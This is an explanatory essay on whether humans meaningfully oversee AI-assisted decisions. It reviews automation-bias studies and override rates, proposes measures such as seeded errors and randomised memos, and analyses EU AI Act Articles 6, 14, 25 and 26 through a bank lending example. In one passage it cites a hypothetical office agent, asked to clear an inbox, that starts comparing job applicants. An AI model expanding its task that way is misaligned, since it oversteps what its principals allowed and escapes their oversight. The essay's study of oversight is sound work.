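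Average accuracy can hide the problem. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports on a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and those with an AI assistant were right 61.7 or 64.5 per cent of the time, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7 per cent of the errors alone and only 20.6 per cent with help. People with help did better when the AI was right, which roughly offset the errors they missed.

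That trade may be acceptable if all errors are equally harmful. A bank that lends to a few extra good customers but turns away the same number of other good customers loses nothing on average. The trade is a poor one, however, if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, as rules on human oversight generally assume.

Expertise sometimes helps people judge AI output for themselves. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud as they used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Because the study had only 20 participants, it describes how experts work but doesn't measure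 how much better they do. Experts could also recognise a bad answer on this task, unlike in the coin-flip trial.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professionals reading mammograms, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Doctors also do not seem more sceptical of advice because it comes from a machine. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at almost the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had made them. Labelling a memo "AI-generated" might therefore change little about how an officer treats it.

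### An AI that gets worse

An officer might work with a good system for years before it deteriorates. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports on a trial of this kind of decline, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent.

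The physicians were not rubber-stamping the AI's answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90 per cent at the start and zero at the end, whereas the physicians scored lower than that at the start and far higher at the end. In the last block, where the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians must have overridden the AI in at least 58 per cent of cases to score as they did. That is a lot of dissent by the standards of most workplaces, but they got about four cases in ten wrong.

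Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly. A physician can reject several answers without concluding that the system is failing, and she may then never report it. The bank depends on similar reports from its officers if it expects them to notice when its model goes wrong.

The study has considerable limits. It tested one skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and few real systems collapse so abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence. A slower decline could be harder to notice, but it would leave more time for someone to compare recommendations with patients' outcomes.

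The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy in which people must form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. The group using it performed no better overall, and in the final block it did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52 against 65 per cent).

This is surprising, because the order of information matters in other research. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more when they saw an AI's recommendation before making their own judgement. Experienced clinicians showed this effect more clearly than the researchers had expected, and deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. The coin-flip trial fits this pattern, since the agent usually spoke first and usually prevailed.

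The two results may not conflict. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer removes one source of influence, but it doesn't give a physician the skill to classify a difficult heart sound. If her first view is little better than a guess, she has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. The final block was also an unusual test, because the AI was always wrong and the visual cues were misleading. With only 48 people split into groups, chance could easily have affected the result. The finding is a reason not to assume that a view-first rule works, but it is too weak to show that such rules do harm.

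### Override rates outside the laboratory

Public bodies rarely plant errors in their own systems, so evidence from real workplaces often consists of an override rate. Two European examples, both now old, are often cited in discussions of human oversight.

In 2014, Poland's labour offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated each person's profile from their answers in a short interview, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared how their superiors would react. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

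In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The risk level affects how much protection the police offer. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the system's score in 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so an override meant more work for the police.

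The computers in both countries may have made the decisions. A short interview seems unlikely to have put more than 99 in 100 people into the right profile. But neither rate measures how often the software was wrong, or whether the few overrides were in the right cases.

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania uses a tool that gives each report a risk score, and staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made a better test possible, because the tool showed some wrong scores and researchers could later calculate what it should have shown. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the tool changed staff's decisions, but that they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. This held even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation.

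Unlike many approvers, the call screeners had information beyond the score, because they spoke to the caller and could look up the family's records. A credit officer with only a memo has no other source. The faulty scores were also calculation errors, which may conflict with the rest of a file more visibly than a slanted summary does. The study still counts against any claim that people inevitably defer, and its advantage over the laboratory trials is that real children were at risk.

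Later research on American courts shows how much judges differ in the quality of their overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent performed better than the algorithm. Encouraging all the judges to override more often would have made most of them less accurate.

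In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised trial in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. In preliminary data, the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. One judge is not much to generalise from, but when this judge agreed with a risk score, the judge would mostly have reached the same conclusion without it.

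### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Reviewers with the same override rate can differ widely in how many errors they correct. In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and two reviewers each override 30. The first reads the files closely, and all 30 of her overrides correct an error. The second picks 30 files at random. Since 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, he can expect to correct 1.5 errors (30 × 0.05) and reverse 28.5 good recommendations.

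| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AI errors corrected | 30 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Good recommendations reversed | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 77 | 50 |

A report to the board would show the same 3 per cent for both reviewers, although one removes most of the errors and the other leaves more errors than there would be with no reviewer. If the board set a target of 5 per cent to match the system's error rate, the second reviewer could meet it by picking 20 more files at random, which would leave 95 wrong decisions.

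The override rate also depends on the mix of cases and the quality of the model. If a bank starts sending only borderline applications to its officers, overrides will probably rise even if the officers read no more than before. Overrides should fall if the bank improves its model. A sudden change in the rate is therefore worth investigating, and a rate of exactly zero over thousands of difficult cases would be suspicious, but neither can show whether the officers decided for themselves.

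### Better measures

Seeded errors come closest to directly testing whether a reviewer catches mistakes. The bank puts files with known faults, such as a memo that leaves out a contract, into the officer's normal queue and counts how many she finds. It must also count how many sound recommendations she rejects, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The bank has to withdraw the test files before they affect a real applicant.

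Small tests produce imprecise estimates. An officer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Pooling results across a team makes the estimate more precise but hides differences between its members. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, because an officer who notices an income with an extra zero may still miss the word "irregular". Seeded errors do not work where two answers are defensible, which is why Herdağdelen and colleagues used a coin flip instead.

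If the bank records the officer's view before she sees the recommendation, it can compare that view with her final decision. If she wrote "lend" and then signed a refusal, the memo probably changed her mind, and the bank can ask what in it did so. It may have pointed out a missed payment she had overlooked, in which case the advice was good. If she wrote "decline" before reading a memo that also recommended declining, she can reasonably claim to have decided for herself. The heart-sound trial suggests that forming a view first does not improve accuracy, but the record still helps the bank judge whether the decision was hers.

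Recording a view takes time, though, and an officer in a hurry may write down whatever she expects the memo to recommend. She also needs to see the original file, because if she relies on a summary by the same language model, the comparison shows only whether the model's recommendation agrees with its summary.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because most software already records it. It can rule out a proper review but can't prove that one took place. If reading the bank statements takes 20 minutes and the officer approved the memo after four, she did not read them all. If the file was open for 40 minutes, she may have read every page or been away from her desk. An average can also mislead, since an officer who spends a minute on each of 70 simple files and half an hour on each difficult one may be using her day sensibly. The bank learns most from these times when it compares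 them with the difficulty of each file.

The most direct way to measure who decided is to randomise the recommendations, which does not require knowing the correct decision. Doing this with real people's pending loans would be unethical, but the bank can use closed files with the names removed. Suppose it takes 200 borderline applications and has the language model write two accurate memos for each. One describes the income as irregular and recommends refusal, and the other describes it as recovering and recommends a loan. The officer sees one of the two, chosen at random. If officers refuse 70 per cent of applications with the first memo and 25 per cent with the second, the choice of memo determined at least 45 per cent of the decisions.

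With 100 files in each group, the bank would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points. It would need about 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. The test gives a rate for a type of file and a way of working. It cannot show who decided a particular loan, because an officer who has read a file with one memo cannot read it afresh with the other.

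The test has to match the officer's ordinary working conditions, with six minutes per file, a full queue and the usual demand for a written justification when she disagrees. If she has an hour per file and knows that somebody is watching, she may open the statements and find the contract when she normally wouldn't, and the result won't show how much she decides for herself in her everyday work. The bank could then repeat the test with 30 minutes per file. If the gap between the two memos shrank from 45 points to 10, the officers were capable of deciding for themselves but lacked the time. If it stayed at 45, giving them more time would not be enough.

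## When does the EU AI Act cover an AI-shaped decision?

A bank could give officers randomly chosen memos to estimate how many loans its language model decides. But the AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, regardless of any such estimate. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the use intended by its provider, the organisation that develops it or markets it under its own name. A system can therefore fall outside those duties even if it settles nearly every case, and may have to meet them even if its users mostly ignore it.

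To classify a system, a provider determines whether the software is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, whether Annex III of the Act lists that purpose, and whether an exception in Article 6(3) applies. A separate route, less relevant to office decisions, covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Definition, purpose and list

Under the Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Not every automated decision-making system meets this definition, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), so some software that people rubber-stamp may fall outside it. A program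 that only applies rules its owners wrote might not count, and the Home Office and Cigna describe their tools in roughly those terms. If an EU authority used a tool like that, the Act might not apply, however quickly officials approved the output.

The Commission had until 2 February 2026 under the Act to publish these guidelines. It published the draft on 19 May, took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines are still expected to shape how national authorities read the Act, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

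A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The definition does not include what customers do with the system. A practical reason is that a provider must classify its system before selling it, when there is no use to observe. The classification may therefore bear little relation to how an office later works.

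Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. It lists specific uses within each area, and a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if it is intended for one of them. One listed use is evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect fraud.

A promise that a person will make the final decision does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid the classification.

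### The exception for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. For each condition, the draft guidelines give examples of systems that meet it and systems that don't.

| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
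|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
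| Prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a case | Recommending an outcome in the case |

A provider that meets one of the four conditions does not also have to prove that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For instance, a system's improvements to a person's work must not alter the rights or economic position of anyone affected. A system that looks for unusual decisions may prompt a person to review them, but that person must go back to the evidence and not just accept the flag.

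A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction about them.

The profiling rule could apply to some attempts to check on approvers. If the bank used an AI system to compare officers' past decisions and identify those who rubber-stamp, the system would seem to meet the exemption's condition on past decisions. But in one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. An AI tool that rated credit officers might lose it for the same reason. The bank could still calculate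 override rates in a spreadsheet.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on sale or into use, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration requirement but kept it. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

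The Commission wants this assessment to describe the system's purpose, the listed use, the condition that applies, and why the system does no profiling. It does not ask for evidence of how the system changes users' decisions. A provider could measure such changes with a randomised test, but it can claim the exemption without measuring them.

### Summaries and connected systems

The draft is weakest on summaries. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or denies healthcare benefits. It reasons that the tool only summarises, and that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt a tool that summarises a conversation between a handler and an applicant, provided the handler was present and can check the summary.

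The conversation example is reasonable, since the handler heard what the applicant said. The medical example relies on a review that a handler with a long queue may skip, and would then miss the kind of bias that Rickman found. The medical example also fits poorly with the Commission's own warning that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

The Commission could answer that the review requirement shows the tool is meant to help people read reports, not to replace reading them. Also, if every summary tool were high-risk, a benefits office might need a formal assessment even for software that shortens its correspondence. But the exemption depends on how people work, which the provider claiming it will seldom see.

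The draft is much stricter about tools that work together. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as a single system. A component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption unless it is genuinely separable and does not feed into that joint output. The same applies to AI agents that act through a chain of linked steps. Without this rule, a provider could split a high-risk system into a summariser, a ranking tool and a drafting tool, and claim that each performed only a minor task.

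Responsibility is less clear when an organisation combines products that nobody sells as one system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one vendor's risk score feeds into other vendors' tools for anaesthesia and ward alarms. A routine update improves the risk score for elderly patients, but the other tools were never tested on the new scores. The hospital's overall system has changed even though no vendor has made a substantial change to its own product. A bank that connects a purchased scoring model to a purchased memo-writing tool could have the same problem.

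### The scoring model and the memo writer

The bank's scoring model is high-risk. It very probably infers its output, as the definition requires, because it bases its estimates on past repayment records. Evaluating creditworthiness is also a listed use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan as a high-risk use. The exception can't apply, because using personal data to predict how reliably someone will repay is profiling.

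The applicant's self-employment probably makes no difference. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, although it would exclude a system that scored them only on business data. The type of loan could matter more. Under the draft, leisure and travel loans are not essential services, so a model intended only for them would fall outside the high-risk class. Assuming that a car loan counts as ordinary credit, the applicant could have the Act's protection when he borrows for a car but not for a holiday, even if he is refused by the same method both times.

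The language model that writes the memos is high-risk too. It recommends lending or declining, and the Commission says a tool that produces a specific recommendation does more than prepare an assessment. It also evaluates the man's economic situation when it calls his income irregular. Even if neither point held, the model would still be high-risk because the memo and the score reach the officer together and jointly influence her decision.

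If the bank removed the recommendation and kept only the summary, it could cite the medical reports example and claim an exemption. That claim should fail if the memo still contains judgements such as "irregular". The claim would be stronger if the memo reported only figures, but a list of accurate figures that omits the man's new contract could lead to the same refusal. Coverage would then depend on the joint-output rule, and the bank would argue that the summary is separable from the score.

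The agent that collects missing documents is harder to classify. The Commission would allow an exemption for a tool that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them. The bank's agent also closes applications, which ends a person's chance of a loan. But it does not assess creditworthiness, so it may be high-risk only if the bank has connected it to the tools that do.

If the bank built the memo writer from a general language model, it is probably both the provider and the deployer. It would then have to carry out the provider's assessments and could not pass that duty to the company that made the model.

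### General chatbots

The officer also asked a chatbot on her own phone whether declining seemed reasonable. She was using it to help evaluate someone's creditworthiness, but its maker may not have intended that use. A test based on intended purpose could therefore exclude the chatbot, even if its answer determined the decision on the loan.

Article 25(1)(c) is meant to deal with changes of purpose. The current text, on the European Commission's page for *Article 25*, covers anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. They then count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original maker stops being the provider of that system, but must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly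 specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Under the draft guidelines, if a company presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. This would make the chatbot high-risk from the start. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the company's examples or advertising promote them.

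Together, these rules seem to close the gap. If a chatbot's maker does not clearly exclude credit decisions, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system and a bank that uses the chatbot for them is a deployer. If the maker clearly excludes them, a bank that uses the chatbot for credit decisions anyway can become the provider, with no right to the maker's help. Either way, some organisation has the provider's duties. Makers will presumably respond by writing clearer exclusions, which would move more of those duties to their customers.

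A court might reject this reading because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a company that says nothing about credit has arguably specified nothing about it. It is also unclear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. Schnurr contrasts two employers. One builds a tool on a general language model to rank job applicants, and clearly becomes a provider. The other gives all its staff a general assistant, and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates before ranking them by hand. It is unclear whether the second employer has changed the assistant's purpose.

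Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. His paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies with a stake in where the threshold is set. His concern is still fair, since a small firm could hardly carry out a provider's assessments because one manager had pasted a CV into an AI system. But a high threshold could exclude decisions that AI has shaped, because an AI comparison of candidates can settle a shortlist even when someone types the final ranking by hand.

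A more basic objection is that Article 25(1)(c) depends on a use that perhaps nobody recorded, and nothing in the loan file would prompt a regulator to ask about it. The officer did not intend to modify anything, and the bank did not know about her question. A provider is meant to assess a system before it goes into service, but the bank could learn of this use only afterwards, if at all. The bank could also argue that a chatbot on an employee's phone was never in use under its authority.

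Supervision may also be divided. Under the European Parliament and Council's changes to the Act, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises a chatbot if its maker also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most organisations that use the chatbot. It is possible that neither would see both the officer's conversation with the chatbot and the loan it affected.

Article 25(1)(c) should work for a tool that a bank builds for credit decisions, because contracts, code and instructions show what the tool is for. It is likely to work badly when staff ask an AI assistant hundreds of separate questions, though these could influence just as many loans. It works better if the bank licenses the assistant and keeps its logs, because the bank can then find out whether officers use it to judge applicants, and would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known.

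Schnurr notes that an agent with access to an organisation's systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose even if nobody deployed it for one. For example, an office agent asked to clear a manager's inbox might start comparing job applicants. The joint-output rule doesn't solve this, because it covers only linked actions that serve an intended high-risk purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could set a clearer threshold.

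### When the rules start to apply

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for systems with a use listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, including Article 25.

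The European Parliament and Council blamed the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Providers that follow such standards are presumed to comply, so without the standards a bank would find it harder to know whether it had done enough.

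If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private bank's systems have no final deadline. Replacing the language model behind the memos might count as a significant change. A scoring model that the bank leaves alone could remain exempt for as long as it stays in service, which gives the bank a reason to keep it.

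## What does Article 14 require of the people who oversee a system?

Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will need people to oversee its scoring model and its memo writer. Article 14 of the AI Act covers this oversight, although it is mostly a rule about design. Its first paragraph, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Article places no duty on the credit officer, so she does not breach it if she signs without reading, but her conduct may be evidence that the provider or the bank has breached it.

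Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act does not list human autonomy as an aim of oversight, although academics and earlier EU guidelines often justify oversight on that ground. Because the aim is to reduce harm, a regulator would have to ask whether an officer's involvement protects applicants. If the aim were to have humans make the decisions, an officer who didn't decide for herself would defeat it.

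The second paragraph also covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that sells one-page memos to lenders with long queues can foresee that some officers will read only the memo. Arguably, then, it has to account for rubber-stamping in its design and can't dismiss it as the customer's fault.

The third paragraph lets a provider build oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the memo software could block a signature until the officer has opened the bank statements, or the instructions could tell the bank to allow enough time for reading them. An instruction takes the provider almost no effort, but its effect depends on staffing that the provider doesn't control. In either case, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

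### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the credit officer would need |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for applicants like the self-employed man, and a view across many files |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training on how a memo can sway her, and reminders as the work becomes routine |
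| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An account of what the memo writer counts as "irregular" income |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Permission to lend against the memo, and enough information to know when she should |
| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A way to halt the memos, or a colleague who can |

The officer has part of the ability described in (d), because the bank's rules let her sign against a recommendation. She lacks most of what (a) requires if nobody has shown her an error rate.

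Point (b) requires only awareness, which may not be enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained for this and still scored lower when some of the advice was wrong. Point (b) also specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for people's decisions, so the bank can't argue that Article 14 covers only machines that act by themselves.

Tools meant to help overseers interpret a system's output (c) can also make it harder for them to stay alert to over-relying on it (b). On 23 September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* on human oversight. It describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but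 easily understood explanation. A credit memo that gives a clear reason for a bad recommendation could have the same effect.

### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

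A second check helps most when it is independent of the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). If both trust the system's confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check may add very little. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other concluded. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests a parallel check, but the Article doesn't expressly stop the second checker from seeing the first checker's answer.

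The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police and border forces are likely to be among the main users of these systems.

### The deployer's part

Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 covers who they are. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left this wording unchanged, so overseers must still be competent. It did weaken the Act's general duty on AI literacy, under which organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

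Article 26 doesn't mention time. The officer has six minutes per file and would need 20 to read the bank statements, so a regulator could find that she lacks "the necessary support". The bank could reply that the same Article lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. That freedom does not override the duty to support overseers, but the Act sets no minimum time or maximum queue, so the two sides could still dispute whether six minutes is enough. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports fair decisions, in part because it lacks provisions on organisational oversight.

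Deployers must also keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as they control those logs. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs could show when the language model produced the memo and what it recommended, but not necessarily whether the officer opened the statements, since that may happen in different software. Six months may be too short to compare recommendations with results, because a borrower can take years to default.

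Under Article 26, a bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the logs with the documents that those rules already require. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that the bank has to monitor only what the financial rules require, which may not include how officers use the memos. The same paragraph of Article 26 that sets the monitoring duty also requires deployers to suspend and report a system that they have reason to think is dangerous. It is less clear whether complying with the financial rules satisfies those duties too. It does not satisfy the rule on overseers, so the bank must still ensure that its officers have competence, training, authority and support.

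### What good oversight would involve

The EDPS paper describes in more detail what overseers need. It states that it does not interpret the law, so a bank that ignored it would not automatically breach the Act. It mainly argues that many oversight arrangements rely on assumptions that are often false, for example that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, or that the person will know what to do with them.

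The paper draws on earlier research to set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first three, at least in outline, but neither mentions intentions, which can matter as much as competence. The EDPS cites a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of hiring and lending, in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

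The paper gives the example of Robodebt, a system Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices and could override them, but their targets rewarded issuing more notices. Many staff approved notices without a proper review. A bank could expect similar results if it gave its officer training and full authority but judged her by the number of files she closed.

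Several of the EDPS's suggestions would suit the bank. Officers could practise on examples of the system's failures and record their own view before seeing its recommendation, and outside auditors could examine how much the officers depend on it. The paper also describes Threat Image Projection, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. This is a form of the seeded-error test, so the bank would not have to invent the method.

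Organisations may eventually get more precise requirements from a European technical standard. In February 2026 the standards committee still had a single draft for logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute, DIN, published on 7 August for comment until 7 October. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft contains requirements and guidance for any sector but is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore be more useful to makers of credit software than to a lender deciding how many files to give each officer.

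The draft could still change considerably. ETUC reports that the draft standard on quality management failed to get enough votes at the same stage and received 1,288 comments. The Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could define what "support" includes.

### Must the overseer also make the decision?

Article 14 does not reserve any decision for a person. Point (b) of the five abilities mentions decisions "to be taken by natural persons", but only as a case where automation bias is a particular concern. The biometric rule supports this reading, because it explicitly requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it, and the Act has no similar requirement for credit.

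Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that overseeing a process and being a necessary part of it are different roles. They compare a person in the decision chain to a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without her. An overseer is more like a switch, because the process runs without her but she can redirect or stop it. One way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. For example, a loan officer is a gate if the loan waits until she signs, but a switch if the bank pays it out after an hour unless she objects.

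By this definition, the officer is a gate because her signature is compulsory, but that does not make her an overseer. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone who has systematic preparation and is in a position to monitor the process and step in, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person who has to click "approve" every time but never exercises judgement does not qualify. If the officer would sign whatever the memo recommended, she is not the actual decision-maker either.

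Baum and Laux propose a general vocabulary and do not interpret the Act's own terms, but their argument has a practical consequence for Article 14. The bank could let its system decide routine applications and have the officer step in where she saw a problem. Instead of spending six minutes on each of 80 files, she could spend half an hour on each of 16, which is enough to read the statements and write a justification. She would no longer sign the other 64, though her signature may have done little for those applicants. Baum and Laux believe that well-run oversight of this kind may protect people better than a formal sign-off. However, someone has to choose the 16 files, and if the system did so, it could leave out the self-employed man because it had classified his income as irregular with high confidence. Data protection law also limits decisions without meaningful human involvement, whether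 or not Article 14 allows them.

The opposing view is that an approver who cannot form an independent judgement fails Article 14, even if she has a working override button. This view relies on the word "effectively" and on the abilities the article lists. An officer who can't tell a good memo from a bad one cannot interpret the output correctly and has no basis for deciding when to disregard it. The EDPS reasons similarly, though not as a matter of law. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it wants deployers to treat the system as if it operated autonomously and arrange oversight accordingly.

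The second paragraph of Article 14 is especially concerned with the risks that remain after the provider has done everything else. A bank officer who accepts every recommendation does nothing about those risks. The bank might answer that Article 14 is about reducing risk, and that she reduces it by deferring to a system whose recommendations are better than her own judgment, but that argument works for the average file and not for the risks that remain.

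The two views are closer than they seem. Baum and Laux also believe that effective oversight requires an ability to assess the system at least partly independently of it. On both views, an officer who cannot judge a memo is inadequate. They differ over an officer who can judge one but does so only in some files. The text supports Baum and Laux on this point, because it requires that she be able to override the system "in any particular situation", not that she reach her own view in every one. A bank therefore has to show that its officer could have recognised a bad memo and acted on what she saw, not that she decided the self-employed man's application herself. That ability is hard to show if the evidence was in statements she had no time to open.

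Baum and Laux accept that one person can both sign decisions and oversee the system, but warn that she would then be supervising a process she is part of. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. At the bank, a colleague outside the lending team could compare hundreds of memos for patterns in how they describe self-employed applicants.

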